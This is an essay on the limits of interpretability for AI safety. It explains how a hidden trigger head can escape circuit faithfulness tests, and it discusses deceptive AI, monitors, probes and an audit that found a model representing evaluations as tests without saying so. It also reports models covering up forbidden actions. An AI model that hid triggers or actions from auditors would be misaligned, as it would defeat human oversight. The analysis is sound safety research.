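Minimality makes the problem worse because it would require a researcher who had included the detector by luck to remove it. On the test prompts, removing the detector has no effect, whichever other components are missing.

Other kinds of ablation don't solve the problem. Resampling from other test prompts gives the detector the same output. Zero ablation could bring the head into the circuit if its constant output is not zero, but the head would then look like a source of a constant rather than a detector. Averaging over general text would hardly help. If the token appears in one text in a million, it moves the detector's average by a millionth, which changes the logit difference by 0.00001. A compact proof would cover the trigger only if the proof's set of inputs included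 it.

The last column of the table shows that a single prompt with the rare token would expose the omission, but a researcher may not know which token to use. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the researcher could try each one in an IOI prompt. If the trigger were a particular sequence of three tokens, however, there would be more than 100 trillion possible sequences, too many to test.

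The same problem can arise without a planted trigger. A test will miss any component that responds only to unusual text, such as another language or a rare document format, if the test never includes that text. In a harmless real case, Nainani and colleagues had to add connections to the IOI circuit when a prompt repeated the recipient's name.

The example does not show that hidden triggers are common. It shows that the circuit would get the same score with or without one:

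$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{trigger})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{no trigger})} = 1.$$

A perfect score is equally likely whether or not such a trigger exists, so a researcher who put the chance of one at 5% before the study should still put it at 5% after seeing the score.

### What 87% is a percentage of

A faithfulness of 87% measures the size of one output, averaged over prompts. It is not a share of the model's computation, which has no agreed unit. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of GPT-2 small's attention heads. Wang and colleagues also count each head separately at each token position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the total, and none of these percentages can be converted into another.

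A circuit's faithfulness score cannot be its share of the computation behind a behaviour. If circuits P and Q have no components in common and either is enough to produce the behaviour, each scores 100% alone. If these scores were shares, they would add up to 200%.

The missing 13% is also a net figure. Components outside the circuit can partly cancel one another, so the sizes of their individual effects could add up to more than those of the components inside it.

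Averaging also hides how the remainder is spread across prompts. If the full model's logit difference were the same on every prompt, the remainder could reflect a slightly smaller difference on every prompt or a fully reversed difference on 6.5% of them.

Circuit searches tend to drop components that matter only in unusual conditions, so the discarded components are not a random sample of the computation. What researchers learn about the components they kept is therefore weak evidence about the rest, which may not be noise even when the circuit looks harmless.

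The size of the remainder also doesn't show whether the omitted components do something important. In the trigger example, the remainder is exactly zero, yet the omitted head reverses the answer when the rare token appears. A large remainder can be harmless, for example when it comes from many small effects that make the model slightly more or less confident. To find out, researchers have to study the remaining components themselves or test the model on other text.

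### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

One convincing example is enough to establish that a model contains a harmful mechanism. Researchers can show that a component produces a harmful behaviour by ablating it, amplifying it and checking the results on new prompts, without a complete account of the behaviour. To show that the model contains no such mechanism, they have to look everywhere one could be.

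Finding nothing can still be informative, but how informative depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability that a harmful mechanism exists and $q$ the probability that the search would find it if it did. If the search never gives a false alarm, the probability that the mechanism exists after the search finds nothing is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,p}{(1-q)\,p + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10%.

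| Chance that the search finds an existing mechanism | Probability that one exists after nothing is found |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A circuit study of IOI belongs in the top row for a mechanism that IOI prompts never activate. A search for harmful behaviour across varied text could belong further down, but researchers need a way to estimate $q$. One way is to give a model a known problem and see how often investigators find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, in which AI agents investigated an intentionally misaligned model. Agents given the paper's interpretability tool did better than those given other tools. The result applies most directly to problems like the planted one, and a problem that arose during ordinary training might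 be harder to find.

A high faithfulness score gives almost no information about $q$, which depends on whether researchers would notice a behaviour they had not thought of. The score measures how well they explained a behaviour they had already chosen.

### How much safety work needs a complete account

Some hopes for interpretability require ruling things out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "The Urgency of Interpretability" that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Amodei contrasts this with the current situation, where people can discover jailbreaks only by trial. Blocking all of them would require knowing how the model responds to inputs nobody has tried.

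In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responds to an argument he used to accept, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. According to this argument, a deceptive AI system could easily produce the outputs people want to see, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda agrees that testing outputs has deep flaws, but thinks the argument leaves out equally serious flaws in interpretability, including the errors its best tools make.

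One of his reasons is that proving a negative is hard. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but showing that a model has no circuit for deception is far harder. "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" he asks, and wonders whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. The trigger example suggests that no percentage would be enough by itself, because it matters which part is missing.

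A comment on the post suggests a way around this problem: someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the other 0.1% and any deception in it. This works in the trigger example because the circuit alone gives the right answer even when the rare token is present. It also removes the need to prove that the discarded part is harmless. But the understood part has to be good enough to use, and one reply to the comment says current explanations fall far short of 99.9%, even for the small parts of models they address. Another objection is that the exact activation values of learned features may carry information that their labels leave out.

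Nanda expects neither interpretability nor testing outputs to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, by which he tentatively means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure about the long run, because large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he cannot predict. He still favours interpretability as one of several imperfect methods, partly because it may make different mistakes from the others. For example, if one monitor misses 20% of problems and another misses 30%, together they miss 6% if their misses are independent, but 20% if the second misses everything the first does.

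In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda describes himself as a convert to probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A probe can be useful even when nobody knows how the model computes the property, so using one doesn't require a circuit explanation, complete or partial.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues that some goals require less understanding of a model than others. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour might require understanding it only on a narrow range of tasks, while formal verification might require understanding it on all tasks. The review uses deception to show how a shallow method can still help. It may be hard to tell a feature that merely recognises deception in a text from a mechanism that makes the model deceive. A method that flags both will raise false alarms, but it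 can still lead investigators to the mechanism. The review also suggests that describing only the components active in worrying situations may be enough.

In work from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to turn another's activations into a written description, and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the auditors checked their findings with independent methods. The findings did not require the descriptions to explain everything else in the activations. However, the absence of testing from a description would have been much weaker evidence that the model had not represented the situation as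 a test.

Two large interpretability teams have moved towards this kind of work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al.) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Its team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

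Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty of complete accounts. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. Such an investigation starts from a known action, so it doesn't require ruling out every other mechanism. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

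Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about reaching a fuller understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that researchers were wrong to think networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons arbitrarily. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and notes that the exact figures depend on what counts as a single job.

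If he is right, researchers could catalog a model's neurons without choosing a task first. This would be a better way to find a hidden trigger than a circuit search on prompts that never contain it, because a neuron that detects the trigger might stand out. But 2% of a million neurons is 20,000, and the detector could be one of them. Knowing each neuron's main function also doesn't show what the neurons do in combination, and a label based on common text could miss a neuron's response to rare text.

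Barez and colleagues warn that using interpretability for safety can create false confidence when understanding is partial, and that safety guarantees built on such understanding may fail unexpectedly. A high circuit score creates that risk when someone cites it as a reason to skip other tests. For example, an IOI score of 100% is no reason to test fewer prompts when checking whether a rare token changes a model's behavior.
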